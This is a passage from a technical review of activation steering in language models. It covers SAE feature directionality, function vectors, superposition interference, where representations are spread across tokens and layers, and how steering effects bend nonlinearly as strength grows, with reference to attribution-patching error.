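The same token can hold different information at different layers. Prakash and colleagues showed this with two stories. The correct answer was "coffee" in the first and "tea" in the second, which reversed the order of the characters and used new drinks. They copied the final token's hidden state from the second story into the first. After layer 56, the model answered "tea", because the state already contained the word. Between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories. At those layers the state contained only a pointer to the first drink, and the first drink in the first story was beer. An experimenter who wants to change the referent has to steer while the state still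 holds this pointer, since steering later changes only the answer word.

Finding the coordinates is harder still, because a difference in means doesn't always give them. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, gave Qwen2.5 3B texts in which an object has one colour in reality and another in a painting, a belief or a memory. A difference-in-means vector intended to switch between the two settings changed the answer 48% of the time, which is within the range of 16% to 58% for random vectors of the same length.

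Interchange along a subspace found by DAS worked much better. Interchanging two dimensions changed 97% of the answers and interchanging four changed all of them, compared with 58% for a random direction. A subspace trained on hypothetical situations also worked on beliefs and past events, so it was not specific to one type of sentence. However, these results are for interchanges, and adding a fixed vector in the same subspace might still fail.

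Changing the colour a model reports also does not guarantee a change in what it infers from that colour. In a related test, Steele and colleagues gave the model a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. Intervening on a subspace trained to change the reported colour did so every time, but the model still named the same recipient as before.

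## Features that carry content and features that point to it

The experiments on articles, agreement and binding used different models and interventions, so their success rates are hard to compare. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a direct comparison by applying one measurement to both factual recall and operations such as copying in Gemma 2 2B. For many sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, the study tested whether removing the feature changes the model's output in the same way in every context. If it does, steering along that feature by a fixed amount is more likely to have a uniform effect.

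### Values, pointers and five tasks

Hoang and colleagues borrow the terms "value" and "pointer" from programming to describe two kinds of feature. A value-like feature is tied to stable information. For example, a feature for Paris is relevant whether the prompt asks for the capital of France or compares tourist destinations. A pointer-like feature is tied to an operation, such as copying whatever followed a pattern earlier in the text. The operation stays the same, but the copied word changes from prompt to prompt. They use "pointer" more loosely than the work on binding, where it meant a copied identifier that attention matches to an address.

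The comparison uses five tasks:

- Literal Sequence Copying: the words "attorney impair georgia all berry" appear early in the prompt, followed by "enlarged". When the five words appear again, the answer is "enlarged".
- Word Content: examples in the prompt pair the words "smell" and "produce" with the label "find". Given a new string of unrelated words that contains both, the model should answer "find".
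- PrOntoQA: the prompt says that every storpist is a stopin, and the model has to complete the same rule for a new character.
- Token Translation: after examples such as "chair" and "Stuhl", the model has to translate "apple" as "Apfel".
- RAVEL: the model has to name the country in which Paris is located.

The first three tasks depend on information in the prompt, so Hoang and colleagues class them as pointer-like. RAVEL depends on facts learned in training, which makes it value-like. Translation is a hybrid, because the prompt sets the target language but the vocabulary comes from training.

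These tasks are rough stand-ins for language processing. Recalling a city's country resembles choosing a word form because both use stored information about a word. Sequence copying resembles coreference because the model has to find an earlier place in the text, but there are no people to tell apart. None of the tasks resembles subject-verb agreement. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), who designed the copying, word-content and translation tasks, also found in *Illusion or Algorithm?* that Pythia models follow patterns of rarer tokens less well. Even copying therefore depends partly on which tokens the model has to copy.

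### Selecting the features

Hoang and colleagues used three SAEs for the hidden states after layer 12, each with about 65,000 features. To find value-like features, they searched for a set that changes a city's country, but not its language or continent, when the features' values are swapped between prompts. For example, replacing these values in a prompt about Paris with those from a prompt about Tokyo should make the model place Paris in Japan. The search selected between 2,828 and 12,900 features, depending on the SAE.

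For the other four tasks, they kept features that were active at the final token in at least 90% of the examples the model had answered correctly. This gave 4 to 78 features per task and SAE. Some features recurred across tasks. In one SAE, four of the five copying features were also among the nine for Word Content. No feature from these four tasks was also a RAVEL feature.

A feature can be active during a task without contributing to it, so Hoang and colleagues removed all of a task's selected features at once. Removing the nine Word Content features from that SAE reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other features with similar activity reduced it to 93.6% on average.

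The selected features mattered more than the controls in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, but the drop in accuracy ranged from 4 to 82 percentage points. The test shows only that the features matter as a group. Some may contribute very little individually, and the next measurement removes them one at a time.

### Do the effects point the same way?

For each feature, Hoang and colleagues took up to 64 contexts in which it was active. In each context, they ran the model from the SAE's approximation of the hidden state, once with the feature and once without it, and compared the logits:

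Δ = (logits without the feature) − (logits with the feature)

Each Δ has one entry per vocabulary token. Removing a feature always subtracts some multiple of the same vector from the hidden state, so any differences in direction between the Δs must arise in later layers.

To compare directions, Hoang and colleagues divided each Δ by its length, giving unit vectors v₁ to v_n for n contexts. The directional agreement score is the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

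C = [1 / (n(n − 1))] Σ_(i≠k) v_i·v_k

Suppose two contexts give identical unit effects and a third gives an effect perpendicular to both. The three pairs have similarities of 1, 0 and 0, so the score is 1/3. If all the effects were identical, the score would be 1.

A feature needs a score of at least 0.80 to count as having a single consistent direction. This is a demanding standard. If some of the 64 effects were identical and the rest were perpendicular to every other effect, at least 58 would have to be identical for the score to reach 0.80.

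A low score can occur when the effects split between two opposite directions, form a few clusters, or all lie in a space of a few dimensions. Hoang and colleagues tested for each of these patterns. They called effects diffuse if they spread over many dimensions, and undefined if no description fitted.

| Pattern of effects | Value-like features | Pointer-like features, including translation |
|---|---|---|
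| One consistent direction | 25 (0.2%) | 3 (1.3%) |
| Low-dimensional | 2,032 (19.1%) | 3 (1.3%) |
| Two opposite directions or several clusters | 26 (0.2%) | 0 |
| Diffuse | 2,589 (24.4%) | 74 (31.0%) |
| Undefined | 5,960 (56.1%) | 159 (66.5%) |
| Total | 10,632 | 239 |

The counts are totals across the three SAEs, and they include a feature once for each task it was selected for. The table leaves out 8,750 value-like features that had too few measurable effects.

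Single consistent directions were rare even among value-like features. The two types differed most clearly in how often their effects were low-dimensional. Depending on the SAE, 14%, 30% or 36% of value-like features had such effects, compared with at most 2% of pointer-like features in any of them. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a feature for France could favour another country in one prompt and another language in the next, so the effects vary in only a few ways.

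However, feature selection could explain much of this difference. Pointer-like features had to be active across prompts with many different answers. If a feature helps the model copy any word, removing it will lower the logit of "enlarged" in one prompt and of a different word in another. The value-like features came from prompts about cities, which have a much narrower range of plausible answers. The translation results fit this explanation, since none of the 57 translation features had a consistent or low-dimensional effect, even though translation relies on stored vocabulary. A fairer comparison would use the same range of answers for both types.

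The score is also stricter than steering requires in one respect, because it covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose removing a feature changes the logits of "are", "is" and "the" by 1, −1 and 3 in one sentence, and by 1, −1 and −3 in another. The two effects have a cosine similarity of −0.64, but both raise "are" relative to "is" by 2. A feature could therefore have a uniform effect on agreement and still have a low score. The score is too lenient about size, because two effects that point the same way count as identical even if one is ten times as large.

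### Steering the operation but not its target

A diffuse effect doesn't mean that steering will fail. A vector that makes a model put verbs in the past tense should favour "walked" after "walk" and "sang" after "sing". The logit changes differ between the two prompts, but anyone who knows the operation can predict both.

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested vectors of this kind, called function vectors, on 12 tasks in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each vector is the difference in means between prompts with worked examples and prompts without them. Adding one fixed vector to the final token's hidden state gave the correct past tense in 82% to 98% of cases, depending on the model, and the correct plural in 85% to 100%. Multiplying the vectors by the output matrix gave mostly unrelated tokens, so they were not just favouring the right answers directly.

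These accuracies come from the best layer and strength that Nadaf found. The prompts also named the operation, as in "The opposite of X is", so the models could often do the task without steering. Averaged over tasks, steering raised accuracy by 25 to 41 percentage points, depending on the model.

Individual SAE features can have a similar effect. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, found features in Gemma 1 2B that activate just before the model completes a task. One is active on "and" in "hot and cold", before the antonym appears. Adding such a feature to prompts without examples usually improved the model's predictions on one task and had little effect on unrelated ones.

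This is evidence about adding a vector, which Hoang and colleagues did not test. Removing a feature shows how much the model relies on it where it is already active, whereas steering usually adds a vector where the feature is weak or absent. But the past-tense and antonym tasks give the model the word to change, so it doesn't have to choose between several earlier words, as it does when it interprets a pronoun. A fixed vector may therefore be able to set which operation the model performs without setting which person or word the operation applies to.

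### Input features and output features

The text that activates a feature can also be a poor guide to what the feature does. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features, which mainly detect patterns in the text, from output features, which promote particular words. They list the 20 tokens that a feature's vector favours most when multiplied by the output matrix. The feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are also on this list.

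The output score measures what happens when the experimenter amplifies the feature after the neutral prompt "In my experience,". For the highest-ranked token on the list, Arad and colleagues calculate

P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

The output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without it.

One feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model was strongly active on "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Amplifying it did not make the model write about anything primary, and at high strength the model only repeated "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

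Features rarely scored high on both measures. Input scores were high in the first half of the model and output scores in the last third, while features in the middle tended to score low on both. Hoang and colleagues studied a layer halfway through a 26-layer model, so they might have found more consistent directions in later layers. But depth can't explain the difference between their two types of feature, because both came from the same layer.

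Choosing features by output score improved steering on AxBench, a benchmark that rates how well steered text includes a concept, follows instructions and reads fluently. In Arad and colleagues' own runs, filtering features this way raised the score from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31. The two- to threefold gain they report is relative to previously published scores. The published score for prompting was about 1.07.

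In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) combined the filter with features labelled from human-tagged posts and chose a separate strength for each feature. Steering with these features worked almost as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but worse than prompting.

The output score suits lexical steering best, because it is high for features that promote a recognisable set of words. It would probably be low for a direction like the past-tense vector, which steers well but doesn't promote any coherent set of words.

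Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give a more general reason to separate what a feature detects from how it affects the output. They prove that the relation between a feature's activity and the output in ordinary text does not, in general, determine the effect of an intervention, because the intervention can move the hidden state in a direction in which ordinary text never varied. In one example, removing the feature that a standard method ranked first barely changed the probability that Gemma 2 9B would answer "Turkish", while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 35% to 40%.

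### Steering grids

Even a feature that promotes a clear output at one strength may do something else at another. Researchers often label a feature from the texts that activate it most and then check the label by steering at a single strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, instead use a grid, steering with single features, several features together, and random directions, each at a range of positive and negative strengths.

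Their clearest example is a feature in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B that they labelled an AI disclaimer, as in "as an AI, I don't have feelings". Without steering, 97% of answers to introspective questions contained a disclaimer. Steering at a strength of −200, about a quarter of the typical length of a hidden state, reduced this to 61%. That fall was predictable from the label, but the share of answers written mainly in the first person plural ("we") also rose from 6% to 100%, which was not. The text remained coherent, and its vocabulary was about as varied as before.

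In Qwen3 1.7B, one feature steadily increased the use of philosophical vocabulary over most of the range of steering strengths. With another, 89% of the outputs at high strength were repeated words or nonsense, and this breakdown explains why the feature's effect seemed to reverse there.

Steering several features together had effects that steering single features did not reveal. Subtracting any one of three Qwen features at a strength of 500 left recipes and instructions intact. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted all three at that strength, 7 of 72 outputs contained meaningless codes in place of content. Random directions that distorted the hidden state by the same amount produced such codes in 6 of 2,400 outputs. Doubling the strength for one of the three features gave a similar distortion and produced codes in 1 of 90, but this is too close to the joint result to be sure that the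 combination is worse. Removing features one at a time, as Hoang and colleagues did, could miss interactions of this kind.

It is unclear how common switches like the one in Gemma are. A search through 50 Qwen features found no other convincing case, but it could easily have missed some because Qwen's text became repetitive at the strengths needed to change its style. Hoang and colleagues measured only one change in strength, from a feature's natural activity down to zero. The few features with a single consistent direction might therefore behave differently if their activity were reduced further or increased instead.

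## Representations spread over directions, positions and layers

Researchers often explain failed steering by saying that the model's representation is "distributed". The word can mean at least four things, with different consequences for someone who wants to add a single vector:

| Information spread over | Effect on steering with one vector |
|---|---|
| Neurons | None, because a direction can combine any number of neurons |
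| Several directions | Harmful if the right mixture of directions changes from one text to another |
| Token positions | Harmful if the experimenter edits only some of the tokens that carry the information |
| Layers | Harmful if the vector comes too late, or if later layers restore the old value |

### Neurons

Researchers often call the individual numbers in a hidden state neurons. A property can change hundreds of neurons and still lie along one direction. For example, if a plural noun raises four neurons by 1 each, adding the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) to those neurons reproduces the whole change.

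Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, compared how many directions and how many individual neurons are needed to read grammatical properties from BERT's 768-neuron hidden states. They projected the hidden states onto a few directions, trained a small neural network to read a grammatical property from the result, and found the smallest number of directions that kept accuracy within five percentage points of the best. Distinguishing 45 parts of speech took between 4 and 10 directions, depending on the layer. When they selected individual neurons instead, they needed more than half of the 768.

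Difference in means deals with this automatically, since it compares every neuron. Only someone who edits neurons one at a time would have trouble.

### Overlapping directions

A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to each other. Language models seem to represent many more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. The cost is interference, where pushing one feature also moves others. If v and f are directions of length 1, adding αv changes the coordinate along f by

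α (v·f)

where v·f is the cosine of the angle between them. With a cosine of 0.3, a push of 5 along v moves the other feature by 1.5.

That shift is the same in every sentence, but its effects may differ. Suppose later layers respond to the other feature only when its coordinate exceeds 2. A shift of 1.5 then changes the output for a sentence where the coordinate starts at 1, because it ends up at 2.5, but not for one where it starts at 0 and ends up at 1.5.

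The experimenter could remove the overlap by steering along v − 0.3f. A push of 5 would then leave the other feature unchanged and still move the target by 4.55. This works for a few known features, but once the other features span the whole space, any steering vector will change at least one of them.

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, derived an upper limit on the damage, assuming that the output depends on the features in a simple linear way. The part of the limit that comes from pushing feature j by δ is proportional to

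δ² Σ_(k≠j) (f_k·f_j)²

In the example above, the overlapping feature contributes 25 × 0.09 = 2.25 to this quantity. Doubling the push would quadruple it.

Small overlaps between features also add up. Miller and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features for Gemma 2 2B, whose hidden states have 2,304 dimensions. Even if those features overlapped as little as geometry allows, the typical cosine between two of them would be about 0.02, so a push of 5 along one feature would move a typical other feature by 0.1. A shift that small hardly matters for a single feature, but the combined effect of shifting about 65,000 features might.

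To test whether less overlap helps, Miller and colleagues retrained this autoencoder with a penalty on overlapping features, inserted it halfway through the model and fine-tuned the model around it. Accuracy on GSM8K did not differ significantly from that of a model trained the same way without the penalty. They then swapped features while the model solved a problem about Mike writing letters. When they replaced the "Mike" feature with one linked to the prefix "aqua", the model wrote about Aquaman but still got the right answer. In tests on 12 first-name features, a stronger penalty made such swaps more isolated. This is good evidence that overlap causes side effects, but reducing the overlap involves fine-tuning the model, which steering is supposed to avoid.

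### Features that need several directions

The choice between "a" and "an" seems to be represented along only one direction, at least in the embeddings, while some models represent the days of the week as a circle, which takes two. But one vector can still steer a property that occupies several directions, because the sum of several vectors is itself a vector. For example, if plural nouns always differ from singular ones by 2 along one direction and 1 along another, adding (2, 1) makes both changes.

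A single steering vector works less well when the right mixture of directions varies from noun to noun. Suppose some nouns require a shift of (2, 0) and others (0, 2). A difference in means over both groups gives (1, 1), which moves each noun half as far as required in one direction and equally far in the other, where no shift is required.

The smallest Pythia model may represent English plurals along multiple directions. Solinsky and Pakhomov found several plural features in its embeddings, each strongest on a different kind of noun. One responds mainly to words for people ("children", "manufacturers"), another to words for objects ("lamps", "trucks") and another to words connected with art, learning and religion ("songs", "saints"). In sentences such as "The man that the dog sees", eight features each had a noticeable effect on the verb.

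They measured each effect by giving one feature the value it has in the paired singular or plural sentence and calculating how much of the gap in verb preference this closed. The most influential feature closed 64% of the gap when they removed it from plural nouns, but only 21% when they added it to singular ones. The percentages for removal sum to 360%, so they can't be separate shares of the total.

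The larger models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, each had one dominant plural feature in all three sentence types tested. In the same kind of sentence, adding Llama's dominant feature closed 69% of the gap and removing it closed 46%. A sparse autoencoder can split a single direction across several features, so Pythia's eight features may not correspond to eight dimensions.

Other methods find much larger subspaces. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divided one layer's hidden states into parts of 32 to 128 dimensions without using labels. A 32-dimensional part mainly carried the token's position, and a 64-dimensional part carried the word the model was about to copy from an earlier pattern. The sizes are all multiples of 32, which is too coarse to show how few dimensions each kind of information needs.

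The number of directions in a representation also differs from the number in its effects. Of the value-like features that Hoang and colleagues removed one at a time, 1,390 affected the logits along three to eight dimensions, and only 27 had effects that fitted into two. Finding a feature's direction more accurately would not remove these extra dimensions, because they arise in later layers.

### The cylindrical representation hypothesis

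In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that overlap between concept directions can alone explain why the same vector works on one prompt and fails on another. They keep the assumption that every concept has a fixed direction, but allow these directions to overlap. They also assume that the difference between any two hidden states is a weighted sum of concept directions.

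The ideal steering vector for a prompt is the difference between the prompt's hidden state and one that would produce a fluent answer expressing the target concept. Gao and colleagues call this vector's direction the axis. Each concept's contribution to the vector has a part along the axis and a part perpendicular to it. The contributions add up to the steering vector, which lies along the axis, so their perpendicular parts must cancel.

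For example, suppose the ideal vector (3, 0) is the sum of (3, 4) from the target concept and (0, −4) from another concept. A real steering vector, averaged over many prompts, will point slightly off the axis. It favours the target concept if it points too far up and the other concept if it points too far down. Gao and colleagues summarise the directions perpendicular to the axis with a plane, which together with the axis gives the cylinder of the name. They divide the plane into sectors that help or hinder the target.

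They then prove that the axis and the steering vector determine how large the sideways part is, but not whether it lies in a helpful sector. With more concepts than dimensions, different mixtures can produce the same difference, so the difference alone doesn't identify the mixture. If a third concept points along (1, 0), for example, the ideal vector (3, 0) could also consist of (1.5, 2) from the target, (0, −2) from the competitor and (1.5, 0) from the third concept.

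The main experiments used 100 concepts, such as C/C++ syntax, in Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. For each test prompt, Gao and colleagues split the steering vector into a part along the prompt's own axis and a part perpendicular to it, then shrank the perpendicular part. When they kept more of the perpendicular part, both the concept and nonsense appeared at lower steering strengths. The hypothesis predicts this, but shrinking one part also shortens the whole vector, so weaker steering overall might explain some of the result.

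Among pairs of prompts for the same concept, those with similar ideal vectors were no more likely to need a similar steering strength (the correlation was −0.034). This rules out one obvious way to forecast which prompts will respond. It doesn't show that overlapping concepts are the reason, since nonlinear processing in later layers could also make similar prompts respond differently.

To look for the cylinder directly, they trained 20 steering vectors of increasing length for each prompt in Gemma. Three directions accounted for 95% of the variation among the vectors, and one direction alone for 79%. But each vector started out as a scaled copy of the same difference, so a dominant direction is partly built into the method. A comparison with random directions is more informative:

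| Range of the average loss | Trained directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Along the axis | 6.05 | 1.59 |
| Around the plane | 0.51 | 0.07 |

The loss is lower when the steered model is more likely to produce the target text. The sectors seem to matter more than chance would suggest, but their average effect is about a twelfth of that of moving along the axis.

Gao and colleagues describe the hypothesis as a conceptual framework that researchers can't verify directly. They got similar results when they repeated the main tests on Qwen2.5 14B, but they took their concepts from text, code and mathematics and did not test agreement or reference. The proof covers only predictions made from the axis and the steering vector, so someone who also measured how later layers respond might still be able to predict the outcome.

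### Token positions

Both "author" and "admires" show that the subject is singular in "The author that admires the teachers is happy", but only "author" does in "The author that the teachers admire is happy". *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (Hao and Linzen, 2023) uses this contrast to study where BERT keeps the subject's number. BERT reads in both directions, so words on either side of the subject can carry its number.

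Hao and Linzen trained a series of linear classifiers to tell singular subjects from plural ones, which gave up to eight directions b_j. They then moved the hidden state's coordinates λ_j along these directions to the opposite side:

h̃ = h − α Σ_j λ_j b_j

Setting α = 2 flips the sign of each coordinate and keeps its size. The strongest setting tested, α = 5 with eight directions, flipped the sign and multiplied the size by four. As in an interchange, the size of the change depends on the hidden state.

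Before the edit, BERT chose the correct verb 91.7% of the time. Editing every token at layer 8 made 84.6% of its choices wrong, and editing only the subject made 42.5% wrong. The effect of editing only the subject depended on the sentence. When no other word marked grammatical number, editing the subject at any layer up to 6 made nearly all the verbs wrong. When the sentence also contained a verb that marked number, such as "admires", editing the subject had no effect, even when that verb was edited too. Hao and Linzen conclude that BERT had also spread the number to other tokens.

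A simple example shows why editing one token may achieve nothing. Suppose the model adds up evidence from several tokens and chooses "is" if the total is positive:

| Edit | Subject | Embedded verb | Other tokens | Total | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | is |
| Subject reversed | −2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | is |
| All reversed | −2 | −2 | −1 | −5 | are |

Reversing the subject lowers the total by 4, most of the original lead, but the verb stays the same. An experimenter who counts only changed verbs would record a complete failure, even though the effect on the logits might be perfectly predictable. When the subject is the only evidence in the sentence, the same edit lowers the total from 2 to −2 and the verb changes.

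Editing every token also had few side effects. When Hao and Linzen applied the edit to words other than nouns and verbs, BERT predicted those words as well as before. The same edit along eight random directions multiplied its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts words) by an average of 52.8. They found similar effects on agreement in 25 other BERT models trained from different starting points.

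Left-to-right models may spread grammatical number less widely. In the smallest Pythia model, Solinsky and Pakhomov found important number features on only three tokens: the subject, the word after it and the last word before the verb. This held even in their longest sentences. But only the subject revealed the number in these sentences, and BERT also kept number mostly in one place when that was the case.

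Binding can also involve several copies of the same information, but the model uses them differently. Changing every copy of a subject's number switches the verb between singular and plural. In the lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues traced, however, changing both copies of an identifier in the same way leaves the answer unchanged. Adding the vector to every token therefore makes sense when several tokens carry the subject's number, but it can prevent an intervention from changing a reference.

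### Layers

When a representation is spread over several layers, a single edit can often still steer it, because each layer adds to a running sum. If three layers each add 2 to a coordinate that encodes grammatical number, the total is 6, and adding −12 after the third layer reverses it. But if a later layer copies the subject's number again from a token that the experimenter didn't edit, it will restore part of the original value. This may be one reason why Shih and colleagues found that replacing the final token's hidden state at one layer had much less effect than replacing it at that layer and all later ones.

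The relevant token can also change with depth. In layers 10 to 12 of BERT, the directions Hao and Linzen found at the subject no longer affected the verb, even when they edited every token. When they trained the classifiers on hidden states at the blank where the verb belongs, an edit at layer 12 reduced accuracy to 7.6%. Number was still encoded linearly and easy to reverse, but the edit needed a direction found at the verb's position.

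### Is coreference more distributed than word choice?

No study seems to have shown this by measuring both in the same way. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) come closest in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, which covers eight tasks, from part of speech to coreference. For each task, they trained a classifier on a mixture of all 24 layers of a large BERT model, with learned weights for the layers. If the weights concentrate on a few layers, the information is probably most accessible there.

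Tenney and colleagues found that information about coreference tended to appear in later layers than information about parts of speech or syntax. Weights for syntactic tasks were concentrated on a few layers, while weights for tasks involving meaning were generally spread across the network. They single out classifying semantic relations and identifying properties of participants as having almost uniform weights, but not coreference. Their method doesn't show how many directions or tokens carry the information, or whether the model uses it.

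Hernandez and Andreas did not test coreference, and neither did Hoang and colleagues. Hernandez and Andreas found that predicting which word another word grammatically depends on took 13 to 20 directions in BERT, more than predicting part of speech did. This suggests that relations between words need more directions than categories of words. But an arbitrary version of the same task took 7 to 12, so the format of the task may account for much of the difference.

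In CausalGym, intervening on one difference-in-means direction captured much less of the effect of replacing the whole hidden state for "he" and "she" than for subject-verb agreement. Gender may occupy more directions than number. Difference in means may also have found a poor direction, since a single direction found by DAS had more effect on the pronouns than replacing the whole state. The pronoun task also doesn't involve choosing which of two people a pronoun refers to.

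The single dimension for "a" and "an" is hard to compare with the two to five dimensions that Dai and colleagues found for binding. The article has only two forms, while their grid has to distinguish several people and several relations. A choice between exactly two people might also need only one direction. The article result also comes from embeddings and the binding result from middle layers, and the number of directions can depend on the layer. Part of speech, for example, took 4 directions in BERT's embeddings and 10 in its last layer.

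## How the output bends as the push grows

Doubling a steering vector's strength may not double its effect, so an experimenter can misjudge what the vector will do even with the right direction, token and layer. This lack of proportionality is called response curvature. It arises in the computation after the vector is added, so it differs from representation curvature, which describes the shape that the hidden states form.

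### The first three terms

Suppose someone steers one sentence at strength α and records the change in a logit difference, Δ(α). For small strengths, a Taylor expansion approximates it:

Δ(α) ≈ aα + (b/2)α² + (c/6)α³

Here a, b and c are the first three derivatives of Δ at α = 0. The initial slope, a, is the effect per unit of strength when the push is very weak. The second derivative, b, is the rate at which the slope changes. If a and b have the same sign, each extra unit of strength does more than the last, and if their signs differ, the effect levels off and may eventually reverse. The third derivative, c, is the rate at which the second derivative changes, and it matters mainly at higher strengths.

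The slope comes from the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that relates a tiny change in each entry of the hidden state to the resulting change in each output. For a single output, such as a logit difference, the Jacobian reduces to one vector, the gradient g, and the slope is a = g·v. Computing g takes only one backward pass through the model, and the same g gives the slope for every steering vector. The second derivative is b = vᵀHv, where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives.

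Steering is proportional only where the first term dominates. If the experimenter wants the second and third terms to add up to at most a fraction t of the first, the strength must satisfy

|b|α²/2 + |c|α³/6 ≤ t|a|α

Dividing by α and multiplying by 6 gives |c|α² + 3|b|α − 6t|a| ≤ 0. By the quadratic formula, the largest strength that satisfies this is

α_max = (−3|b| + √(9b² + 24t|a||c|)) / (2|c|)

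With a = 1, b = 2, c = 3 and t = 0.5, this Taylor radius is 0.41. At that strength the first term is 0.41, and the other two are 0.17 and 0.04, which add up to half the first. The formula is conservative in that it adds the sizes of the last two terms even when they have opposite signs and partly cancel. But it ignores all later terms, so it gives no guarantee about the full model.

The rescaling before the output matrix can produce such a limit. If v has length 1 and is at right angles to a last-layer hidden state of length L, the coordinate along v after rescaling is proportional to α/√(L² + α²). Its first three derivatives at zero are proportional to 1/L, 0 and −3/L³, so for t = 0.5 the formula gives a radius of exactly L. A push as long as the hidden state has 71% of the effect that the slope predicts, and doubling that push increases the effect by only about a quarter. This is one reason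 to express strength as a fraction of the hidden state's length. The results of Klerings and colleagues on tense also suggested doing so.

### How far the linear account holds

*A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, tests this kind of radius on eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, two of which are not transformers. It uses 120 inputs per model and seven methods of finding directions, and compares the radius from the formula with the largest push at which the linear account held in actual runs.

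Predicted and measured radii correlated at 0.49 to 0.80, depending on the model, among the examples where both could be resolved. The derivatives at zero therefore help predict where proportionality ends. Proportionality usually ended early. At strength 1, the linear account failed on 92% of inputs in the median combination of model, layer and method, and on at least 52% in each of the 43 combinations.

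The 92% figure is hard to apply to other experiments. Strength 1 has no fixed meaning, since doubling the length of v halves the radius. A small slope also shrinks the radius. In the example above, lowering a from 1 to 0.01 reduces the radius from 0.41 to 0.005, so a direction that barely affects the next word will fail the test.

The post also expands the model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the next word. The loss can curve even when the logits change linearly. If steering raises the logit difference between two words from 0 to 2 and then to 4, the loss for the favoured word falls by 0.57 and then by only 0.11. Some of the failures may therefore come from the softmax.

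The radius was a poor guide for choosing the strength. In a benchmark for making a model forget dangerous knowledge without losing its general abilities, a fixed strength worked well. Setting the strength by the formula removed less of the knowledge and also reduced general ability below the required level, at every tolerance tested. The fixed strength that worked was between 3.1 and 53.7 times the radius, depending on the tolerance. Steering can evidently be useful well outside the range where its effect is proportional to its strength.

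A second test, on steering a chat model's personality, was more favourable to the adaptive strength. An AI judge rated it above the strongest fixed strength on both effect and coherence for 37 of 45 prompts, but with a smaller judge this fell to 21. The strongest fixed strength is also a weak baseline, because very strong steering tends to ruin the text.

### How accurate a gradient is

Activation patching reruns the model with each component's activation replaced in turn. Attribution patching approximates this using only the first term. It multiplies the gradient by the difference δ between the original and replacement activations, which estimates the effects of all components from one backward pass. The error in this estimate is the combined contribution of all later terms.

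Gradient estimates can be too high or too low. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compares estimated and actual effects for connections between components and finds only a weak relation (R² = 0.27), with estimates about twice as large as the effects. In its worked example, the effect rises steeply at first and then flattens, so an estimate based on the initial slope is too high. In the LessWrong tests, the gradient captured only 23% to 47% of the actual effect at strength 1. Multiplying every estimate by the same correction factor would therefore not work.

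*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that most of the error came from the network after the patched component. The whole computation curved 2 to 66 times more than the neuron's own activation function, and the two curvatures were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). An experimenter therefore can't predict how the output will bend by looking only at where the vector is added.

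The correction adds the second-order term, ½δᵀHδ. In Llama 3.1 8B, on a task where the model has to produce the right name, this reduced the error for the five most important attention heads from 19.8% to 8.4%. Splitting the change into five steps and recalculating the slope and curvature at each one reduced it to 3.5%. But in Pythia 410M on the same task, the one-step correction raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%, because the change was too large for the expansion to be accurate. Using five steps lowered the error to 18.0%.

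Zhang and Wang also use the ratio of the second term to the first, |b|α/(2|a|) in the notation above, as a warning sign of a bad estimate. In Pythia 410M, a ratio over 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad.

Another remedy is to measure the slope halfway through the push. If the response is aα + (b/2)α², its slope at α/2 is a + bα/2, and multiplying that by α gives the exact effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, use such midpoint gradients to analyze interchanges. The drawback is that the experimenter has to run the model with the intervention half applied.

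Tanyel and Ayvaz also infer from the first-order approximation that if a change is split into two parts at right angles, the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other has the opposite effect. On film reviews in Qwen2.5 0.5B, a direction found by distributed alignment search (DAS) in the final hidden state had three times the effect of replacing the entire state, so the rest of the state must have contributed about minus two times the effect of the full replacement. Training DAS to match the effect of the whole state, rather than to make the answer as likely as possible, removed most of the excess. This supports the suspicion that the very high DAS scores in CausalGym came largely from the search.

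### Sharp and flat directions

A single vector has one curvature, b, but an experimenter may want to know which parts of the vector cause the bending. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, study this with what they call the steering Hessian. They choose a target word that signals the desired behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, and define the loss as minus the logarithm of its probability. The steering Hessian contains the second derivatives of the average loss with respect to the steering vector:

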